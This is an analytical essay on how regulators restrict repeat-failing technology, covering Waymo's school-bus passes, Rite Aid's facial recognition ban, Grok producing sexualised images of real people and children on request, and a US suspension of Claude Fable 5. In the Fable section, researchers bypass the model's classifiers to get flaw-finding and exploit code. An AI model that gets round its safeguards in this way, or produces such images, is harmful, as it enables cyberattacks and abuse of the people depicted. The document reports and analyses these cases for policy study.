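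Careless drafting may also make it harder for the DMV to act against a deployment permit. Two of the clauses that let it do so refer to a danger from the company's "testing" of vehicles, so a company that had finished testing could argue that neither clause applied to it. In urgent cases, the DMV can use a separate clause on imminent hazards, which correctly refers to deployment.

Before the DMV grants a permit, it must be satisfied that a company's cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". It can suspend or revoke the permit if they do. The words "exacerbating injury" fit the Cruise case because another driver hit the pedestrian first. But the definitions in the deployment rules do not explain what makes a risk unreasonable, and they set no threshold for the number or rate of failures.

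"Unreasonable" could plausibly mean two things, and they can lead to opposite decisions. If it means worse than a human driver, a company with a good crash record can keep its permit despite a serious fault. If it means a risk that the company could remove at a reasonable cost, a known fault that remains after an attempted repair may be unreasonable however good the rest of the record is. The older test, whether the cars were "safe", was no clearer.

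### Police notices and mileage reports

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving was dangerous. The rule sets no fine for a notice and no threshold for how many notices should lead to action. The notices give the DMV a record of failures that someone outside the company observed, which the agency lacked in the Cruise case.

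Companies must also submit the crash reports they send to the federal government, quarterly reports of cars that became stuck on the road, and the miles each car drove. With records of both failures and exposure, the DMV could run the kind of sequential test that would have raised an alarm at Bristol. Miles are a sensible measure of exposure for crashes in general, but for a fault that appears only near stopped school buses, the right measure is the number of such buses the cars encountered, because most miles include none.

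No regular report contains that number, but the DMV can require a company to identify every incident of a given type and the software version each car was running. That would let the DMV compare failures before and after a fix. If the company doesn't respond, the DMV can suspend its permit after giving notice.

### Twenty-five school buses

Waymo's record in Austin shows how much such a comparison matters. Cameras on every bus in the city's main school district record vehicles that pass while the bus has its red lights flashing and stop arm out. A contractor screens the video, and the district's police decide whether to send the owner a $300 citation. Waymo plays no part in finding these failures, so the count does not depend on what it chooses to report.

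On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since term began in August, about 1.5 a week. In one case, according to the district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, which reached most cars in mid-September 2025, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. A car that had stopped for a school bus would then sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on, so the fix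 gave priority to staying still.

The table combines the district's count with the dates of the repair. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 passes to 14 November, and the station's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four later ones.

| Date | Event | Passes since August |
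|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo starts installing the fix and assures the district that updates are in place | 14 |
| 14 November | Last recorded pass before installation ends | 19 |
| 17 November | The fix is on every affected car | 19 |
| 1 December | First recorded pass after the fix | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall | 20 |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more passes | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker's mistake | 24 |
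| 14 January | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route | 25 |

The district complained that five of the first 19 passes came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Those five show that the assurance was premature, but not that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it and the cars involved may have been running the old software. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and described software that all of them already had, so the update and the recall count as one repair when assessing the passes that followed.

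The evidence on whether the fix worked comes from the six passes from 1 December onwards. They happened over about six weeks of term, or one a week. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about nine passes in that time. Even if that rate had not changed, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing six or fewer. The figures to mid-January are therefore consistent with a modest improvement or with none.

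At least one of the six had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

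Waymo could argue that this was a human error unrelated to the software fix. That is a fair argument about whether the repair removed the original fault. It is much less persuasive about whether Waymo can safely offer rides near school buses, because the remote workers are part of the service. Saparning's idea of judging a whole deployment, including human supervision, suits this case better than judging the software alone.

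### The request to stop

In its letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its fix had made the cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses. Schools in Atlanta made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026).

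In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that Waymo cars illegally passed buses two or three more times after the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo had reported "successful validation" of the fix before installing it. If a company's tests succeed but the failure continues on the road, the regulator should give its next tests less weight unless the company has changed how it tests.

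The district could send Waymo citations but could not order it to stop, because Texas law bars local bodies from regulating driverless cars. At $300 each, 25 citations came to $7,500. A 2025 law let the state's motor vehicle department authorise and suspend driverless services, but companies did not need that authorisation until 2026. During the months when the buses were most at risk, Waymo could deploy in Texas because no law banned it.

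Federal agencies had more information but no permit they could suspend. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo had driven around a school bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) that similar incidents had very likely happened before. The inference from mileage was sensible, and the Austin videos soon confirmed it. On 24 November the agency asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating during school bus hours, and whether it would file a recall. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, but it can only make recommendations.

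On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. A recall query can lead to another recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

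NHTSA's statement is hard to reconcile with the Austin school district's count of 19 passes before the fix and six after it. If the agency's list includes all 19 earlier passes, it must also include at least 20 later ones, most of which the district never reported. Those additional passes may come from other cities or from Waymo's own records. Outsiders cannot check because NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

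There is also evidence of later improvement. Jim Harris (2026) still put the Austin total at 25 in April, and Waymo said in November that it had received no citations since March. If the cars had kept passing one bus a week, the chance of ten weeks without a pass would be about 1 in 22,000. The first fix probably left much of the problem unsolved, and something Waymo did afterwards seems to have reduced it, at least in Austin.

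### Eight thousand human drivers

Human drivers pass the same buses far more often in total than Waymo's vehicles do. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that 8,000 drivers did so between mid-August and 10 February. Waymo's 25 passes are about 0.3 per cent of that number. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them before the Waymo did.

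Waymo also has far fewer cars. Harris divides the 8,000 passes by the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin and gets one pass for every 263 vehicles. For Waymo, with just over 100 cars, he gets one for every four, a rate 65 times as high. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives all day. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo at about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car, while an average American car covers a little over 200. Adjusting for mileage reduces the ratio to about 14. Leaving out suburban drivers who rarely meet the district's buses would reduce it further.

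Waymo's cars therefore probably did worse than human drivers before the fix, but how much worse is uncertain. Waymo's claim that they did better afterwards might be true, and the company could support it by publishing how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, offered another comparison. He said that about 98 per cent of people who received a citation in the first semester did not get a second, and told the Texas Tribune (2026) that "The Waymos were not learning". The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. Only about one vehicle in 263 received a citation, so very few drivers would have received two even if they had learned nothing from the first. The 2 per cent repeat rate is about five times the average vehicle's chance of getting a citation.

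Pickford also treated more than 100 cars as a single driver. The comparison is numerically unfair, since a larger fleet will collect more citations, but it is a reasonable way to assign responsibility. One company controls the software in every car and can correct all of them within days, which no one can do for human drivers. If a fleet's main safety advantage is that the company can repair every car at once, a failure that continues after the repair is more serious evidence than the same failure by thousands of unconnected people.

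### Whether a good average is an answer

Waymo answered the complaints partly with its overall record, telling Fox 7 Austin that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. If Waymo's own figure is right, there is a strong argument against the order the district wanted, which would have banned Waymo for eight hours of every school day. The ban would have put more human drivers on the road when children were walking to school, so it might have prevented a few illegal passes but caused more injuries than it avoided.

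Waymo's good average safety record is a poor argument against a narrower restriction. The company could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops during the hours when school buses run, or made them wait until a stopped bus had moved away. Either restriction would have preserved most of the safety benefit, because almost all of the fleet's driving has nothing to do with school buses. Similarly, one Bristol surgeon's good overall results were a reason to let him keep operating, but they had no bearing on the newborn operation he gave up.

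Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because nearly all illegal passes of school buses harm nobody. Austin alone recorded 8,000 illegal passes in about six months. In the whole United States, vehicles other than the buses struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA. So 25 harmless passes are almost no evidence of how dangerous the next would be.

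The inequality from the first section gives a rough answer. If keeping the cars away from bus stops would do a tenth as much harm as leaving a real fault in place, an authority should impose that restriction once it thinks the fault is more than about 9 per cent likely to persist. The pass on 1 December, two weeks after the fix reached every car, was probably enough evidence to exceed that threshold, and the three passes later that month certainly were. These passes would not have justified revoking Waymo's permission to offer rides in Austin.

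### A freeway ban without a crash

In November 2026 the California DMV placed roughly this kind of restriction on Waymo for a different fault. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways but let it keep driving elsewhere.

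Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing collided on Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026. Waymo then also paused freeway driving in its other cities.

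The three cars on Route 101 should probably count as one failure, since they ran similar software and met the same closure. The order seems justified by the earlier failures and the attempts to correct them. Passengers can still take slower roads, while a car that enters a closure at freeway speed could kill the people working there.

The DMV has been less exact about how the restriction will end. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Under the 2026 rules, Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data that describe its corrections, and the DMV must agree once it is satisfied. A company must test its cars for at least 25,000 miles before it can add a new type of road to its permit, but the rules set no minimum for returning to a type of road where its cars have repeatedly failed.

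## Bans on a single capability: Rite Aid's facial recognition and Grok's image editing

California's freeway order limited where Waymo's cars could drive, but an authority can also ban a single capability and leave the rest of a company's business alone. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, by agreeing not to use facial recognition for five years. Regulators have had more trouble with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which, when users asked, edited photographs to make people appear undressed. Rite Aid could switch off its system without affecting anything it sold, whereas an image model like Grok's has many harmless uses and users can reach Grok in more than one way.

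### How Rite Aid's system flagged shoppers

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The details come from the FTC's (2023) complaint in federal court. Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid put at least tens of thousands of people on a watchlist, often using blurry stills from security cameras or pictures from employees' phones. Cameras captured customers' faces as they came in, and a vendor's software compared them with the watchlist and scored how likely each pair of pictures was to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid chose with its vendors, employees received an alert with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, employees were told to approach them, ask them to leave and call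 the police if they refused. The alerts usually left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

A system like this can produce mostly false alerts even if the software is rarely wrong. Suppose one shopper in 10,000 is on the watchlist, and the software always recognises that person but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 shoppers, it will produce one correct alert and about ten false ones. The vendor could truthfully call the software 99.9 per cent accurate, yet about ten of every eleven people staff confronted would be innocent. The number of alerts is therefore a better measure of exposure here than the number of faces scanned.

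### Evidence of false matches

Rite Aid never worked out how many of its alerts were false. Its policy required employees to record what came of each alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two-thirds blank. They still recorded thousands of false matches in those months, and the FTC found signs of more in the times and places of the alerts:

- More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist.
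- More than 2,000 came so soon before or after an alert for the same person in a distant place that one person could not plausibly have caused both.
- One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days.
- An entry from the Bronx, in New York, set off more than 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of these, and every one was a "Bad Match".

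The near-simultaneous alerts are much stronger evidence than distance alone, which is weak because thieves can travel. At least one alert in each conflicting pair must be wrong, and the FTC could establish that without relying on employees' written records. Other regulators could look for similar contradictions in an operator's logs when the operator has not counted its own failures.

One bad photograph, the Bronx entry, caused nearly 5 per cent of all alerts in that period. Treating those 1,000 alerts as independent failures would be misleading because they had the same cause. But Rite Aid left entries on the watchlist after they had produced many false matches, which is evidence that it did not correct faults it could see.

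According to the complaint, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60 per cent of the stores with the system were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20 per cent of all Rite Aid stores. Low-scoring alerts were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

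### What the company had not tested

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC therefore did not have to prove a particular error rate. It argued that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition was unfair because the company had failed to take reasonable precautions.

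Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor for test results, even though the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot without measuring how often the alerts were false. When it changed vendors, it again bought software without evidence that it was accurate. Employees did not have to check a customer's identity before ordering the customer to leave, and most watchlist entries had no name to check against.

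This approach has a clear advantage over counting failures, because a company cannot protect itself by refusing to measure them. Its weakness is that people can disagree about which precautions are "reasonable", and because Rite Aid settled, that question was not argued in court.

The FTC gave repetition more weight when it explained why it needed an order covering future conduct. It alleged that Rite Aid had used the facial recognition system for at least seven years, continued despite customers' complaints, and stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. Rite Aid still ran pharmacies and could start using the system again.

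The FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order that settled a case about weak protection of personal information. The order required the company to run a security programme, choose vendors that could protect the data and keep records of what it did. The FTC alleged violations since at least 2017, including security reviews done by telephone and barely documented. Outside assessors had warned Rite Aid about some of the problems in January 2020 and January 2022. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that the FTC's 2020 investigation began by looking at compliance with that order.

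The alleged breaches are good evidence that Rite Aid supervised its vendors badly and responded poorly to orders. They are much weaker evidence about false matches, because the 2010 order did not cover facial recognition accuracy. The FTC had never ordered Rite Aid to fix the matching and then seen the company fail to do so. The OCC's former policy on persistent weaknesses would have required that kind of failure in a bank's case.

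### The ban and the way back

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or online for five years. It imposed no fine. If the company wanted to use such a system afterwards, it would first have to assess the risks in writing. IAPP's *Biased AI systems face the music* lists what the assessment had to cover, including:

- the results of accuracy tests, and whether accuracy differed by race, sex, age or disability
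- the data and methods behind the software
- the areas where the stores were and the training staff would receive
- whether customers could avoid the system without losing access to services

Rite Aid would have to repeat the tests at least once a year and tell people when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert. According to the FTC's summary of the settlement, it would also have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm.

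These conditions would have exposed most of the faults in the old system. But IAPP's list contains no maximum error rate, so the company could have tested thoroughly and then argued that a poor result was acceptable. According to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5*, the order also did not appoint an independent assessor for the facial recognition programme. The FDA used a stronger safeguard with Ranbaxy, which had to pass an outside audit before the agency would trust its data again. The fixed term is also hard to justify, because a company that repaired everything in one year would still have to wait another four.

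Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* quotes the company's argument that the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had stopped using it more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating the technology. The point about scale has some merit. The complaint describes about 130 stores as a majority of those using the system, so it probably ran in fewer than 300 of the chain's more than 2,000 stores at that time. But the system ran for eight years, which is too long for a pilot. The early end date weakens the case that the order was urgent more than it weakens the case for the order itself, because Rite Aid could have restarted the system at any time.

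The FTC acted too late to protect the shoppers in the complaint. Nobody will learn whether its conditions for letting Rite Aid resume facial recognition were good enough, because the company had closed all its stores by October 2025 (Washington Examiner, *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide*, 2025), well before the ban could expire.

### Deleting the models

Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and videos it had collected for the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Perkins Coie reports that Rite Aid had to tell non-government recipients of the material to do the same and confirm it in writing. Lawyers call ordering a company to delete models "algorithmic disgorgement", by analogy with orders that make a wrongdoer give up its profits. The FTC had already used this remedy against Everalbum, a photo app maker.

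Deletion stops a company from benefiting from data it should not have collected or used, and makes it harder for the company to start again. The regulator only has to link the model to that data, not show that the model is dangerous.

The order removed the capability from Rite Aid but not from the market. Facial recognition software usually uses a general model, which the vendor has trained in advance, to turn any face into a list of numbers. The software then compares that list with the ones stored for people on the watchlist. Deleting the stored lists would stop Rite Aid from recognising those people. But unless the vendor had trained its general model on Rite Aid's pictures, it could keep the model and sell the same software to another shop.

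### Grok's images and xAI's restrictions

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users had it undress children in photographs and put them in sexualised positions. She cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

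A regulator does not need to compare the number of sexualized images of children with Grok's total output, because no number of harmless pictures makes one such image acceptable. The total becomes useful later, when the regulator judges whether a repair has lowered the failure rate.

X first responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users who make such images deserve blame, but punishing them afterwards does not undo the harm to the person pictured, and xAI could have made Grok refuse beforehand. Supreme Beef had a better excuse for the bacteria in its beef than xAI had for these images, because Supreme Beef could not see which trimmings were contaminated, while Grok received both the photograph and the request.

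On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but left the capability intact. Five days later it restricted image editing for all Grok users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*). The second restriction did not fully work. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. The safeguard was therefore failing on easy cases, although the finding does not give a failure rate.

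### What each authority stopped

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Indonesian officials cited preliminary findings that Grok lacked effective safeguards against sexual images made from photographs of real people. Malaysia's communications regulator cited repeated misuse and complained that X had answered its earlier notices mainly by pointing to tools for reporting images after the fact. Both governments blocked the whole chatbot, including its text answers, although their evidence concerned images.

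Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X told the regulator it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X made written commitments, but reserved the right to block Grok again. The blocks seem justified under the inequality in the first section, because the images were doing serious harm and people could use other chatbots for a few weeks. Restoring access is harder to defend if the regulators relied mainly on what the company said, since Reuters could still get the images by asking Grok for them.

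British and European authorities have investigated for much longer without withdrawing access. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. Ofcom opened a case on 12 January, citing reports that people were using Grok to create and share undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned to run its own tests in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled.

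In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. It dropped age checks from the case after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified users see pornography, but kept the questions about illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the case as open in its 14 October update. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one.

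Ofcom's case concerns X's duties as a platform, not the editing feature or the model itself. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block the whole service. It cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation. X could therefore satisfy Ofcom by removing the feature from its platform while Grok's own app still offered it. Britain's data protection regulator can examine both services, and its separate investigation covers X and xAI, as Figueiredo (2026) reported.

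The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still pending in December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, it could find a breach from the reports alone, without deciding how many images make a pattern. Like Ofcom's case, this one is about the platform's conduct and has not cut off access.

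### The EU's ban on an output

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the capability itself. An amendment to the AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems that companies sell for this purpose and systems they sell without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that providers must prove their systems comply and that national authorities can take unsafe ones off the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

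The rule specifies precisely what a system must not produce but leaves room for dispute about safeguards. A regulator does not have to wait for repeated harm before acting. In March, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement described an exemption for systems with "effective" safety measures, whereas the May agreement required "reasonable" ones. A regulator could prove that measures were ineffective by getting the system to produce the forbidden images. To prove them unreasonable, it would probably also have to show what a competent company would have done. Repeated failures after a repair would help prove unreasonableness, but the text as described does not specify how many are needed.

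Enforcement is untested too. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the EU has not yet fully enforced the old ones. She has a point about Grok, which the Digital Services Act reaches through X, but the new ban also covers a small company that sells a nudification app and runs no platform.

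### When a capability can be removed alone

The order against Rite Aid was more precise than the Asian blocks on Grok because facial recognition had its own cameras, watchlist and alerts. The company could remove all of these and still sell medicines, and no other system in its shops could identify a shoplifter by face. An authority can order a company to remove a capability like that and check that the equipment and data are gone.

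Image editing is different. A model that can change the colour of someone's coat can also change how much the person is wearing, and it has no separate part for undressing people that an engineer could take out. A developer can act at three levels:

| Method | What it stops | How the capability can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature, such as a button for editing photographs | Editing through that feature | The same model makes the image through another app, or from a written description |
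| Filter requests and finished images | Most of the images the filter recognises | Users reword the request, or the filter misses the image |
| Retrain or replace the model | The ability itself, if the training works | Related skills combine to produce it again, or further training restores it |

Removing the feature is enough if only that feature can produce the harmful output. If several features share a model, the company needs a filter on each of them or a change to the model. Changing the model targets the ability itself but is the least certain remedy, because people have often recovered abilities that developers tried to train out of image models. It can also make the model worse at harmless tasks, such as medical illustration.

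Deleting the whole model would be certain to remove the capability, but it would also remove everything else the model does. There may be a separate argument for deleting Grok's model. Vergnolle refers to accusations, so far unproven, that xAI trained it on child sexual abuse material. If a court found them to be true, a regulator could argue for deletion based on where the data came from, as the FTC did with Rite Aid, even if the safeguards worked well.

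A regulator should therefore define the capability by its output and test every feature that might produce that output. If xAI disabled photo editing on X but an investigator could still get the same images from the standalone app, an order covering only the editing feature would have failed even though xAI had obeyed it. Banning that type of image would cover both products, but the order would have to state how often the system may fail in testing, since no filter catches every request. For sexual images of children, that limit should be as close to zero as testing can establish.

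The results would also help the regulator decide how much to restrict. If the images kept appearing through other features after each repair, the regulator would have evidence for a wider order, up to withdrawing a whole model, as the US government ordered for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

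## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The authorities that acted against Grok could cite images it had already produced. When the US Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had been public for three days and had no record of repeated failures. The department had a demonstration that researchers could bypass some of the model's safeguards, and it predicted that others would use the model for cyberattacks.

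### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that before the release it had worked with the US government, a British government institute and private testers for thousands of hours to look for weaknesses.

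Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, which he did that day.

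Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a government request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. All three accounts could be partly true, since a company can refuse a request without having seen the evidence for it.

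At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. The order formally restricted who could use the models, but it worked as an interim suspension. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which made the loss easier for customers to bear.

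### What the bypass proved

Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

The company gave its fullest account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Sacks thought the bypass was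 much more serious and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

The disagreement is partly about what a small failure implies. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones. It says Amazon's results fall within that margin. If so, the researchers obtained help that Fable could safely have given anyway. But a technique that gets past the classifiers on borderline requests may also work on plainly dangerous ones, and these classifiers were protecting a model that Anthropic considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. The obvious way to find out was to test the technique on plainly dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but neither side seems to have published test results that would settle the question.

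Anthropic also argued that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. After three days, that is weak evidence of safety. If a model enabled one serious attack every 100 days on average, there would be a 97 per cent chance of no attack in the first three days, and victims might take weeks to notice one that did happen.

### How much a prediction should have to show

Anthropic argued more convincingly that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Security experts generally agree that people can bypass every current model's safeguards in some way. Suppose testers can find a narrow bypass in 99 per cent of badly protected models and 95 per cent of well-protected ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds that a model is badly protected by only 1.04. If they can find a universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities,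 in 40 per cent of badly protected models and 2 per cent of well-protected ones, finding one multiplies those odds by 20. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable when Anthropic restored it.

The government could reply that it did not need to be very sure. If a major attack on the banking system would do 99 times as much harm as a few weeks without Fable, the inequality in the first section justifies a suspension at a probability of 1 per cent. This is a strong argument for acting early, but the calculation should include only the harm that a suspension would prevent. Suspending Fable prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from another public model. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That would justify an order against Fable if the bypass gave users Mythos's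 most dangerous abilities, but whether it did was in dispute.

A regulator relying on prediction therefore needs evidence about the bypass as well as the model behind it. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that covers much of this. It would score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond tools that are already widely available?
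- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

These are sensible questions, but the proposal does not specify a score at which a government should suspend a model. The first question is also flawed because, if each new model is slightly more capable than the last, a bypass will always look minor compared with what is already on sale, even after ten releases have added up to a dangerous increase. A regulator should also compare the bypass with a fixed baseline.

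For a suspension of a few days, reasonable grounds on each question would probably be enough. To keep the model off the market longer, the government should have to show that serious misuse is likely enough to justify the suspension, using tests run by someone independent of both the developer and the company that raised the alarm. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Amodei had argued days earlier that governments should be able to block a model if "third-party assessment" found unacceptable risks.

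Independence mattered because the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had then labelled it a "supply chain risk". Without published evidence, outsiders can't rule out that the dispute influenced the order.

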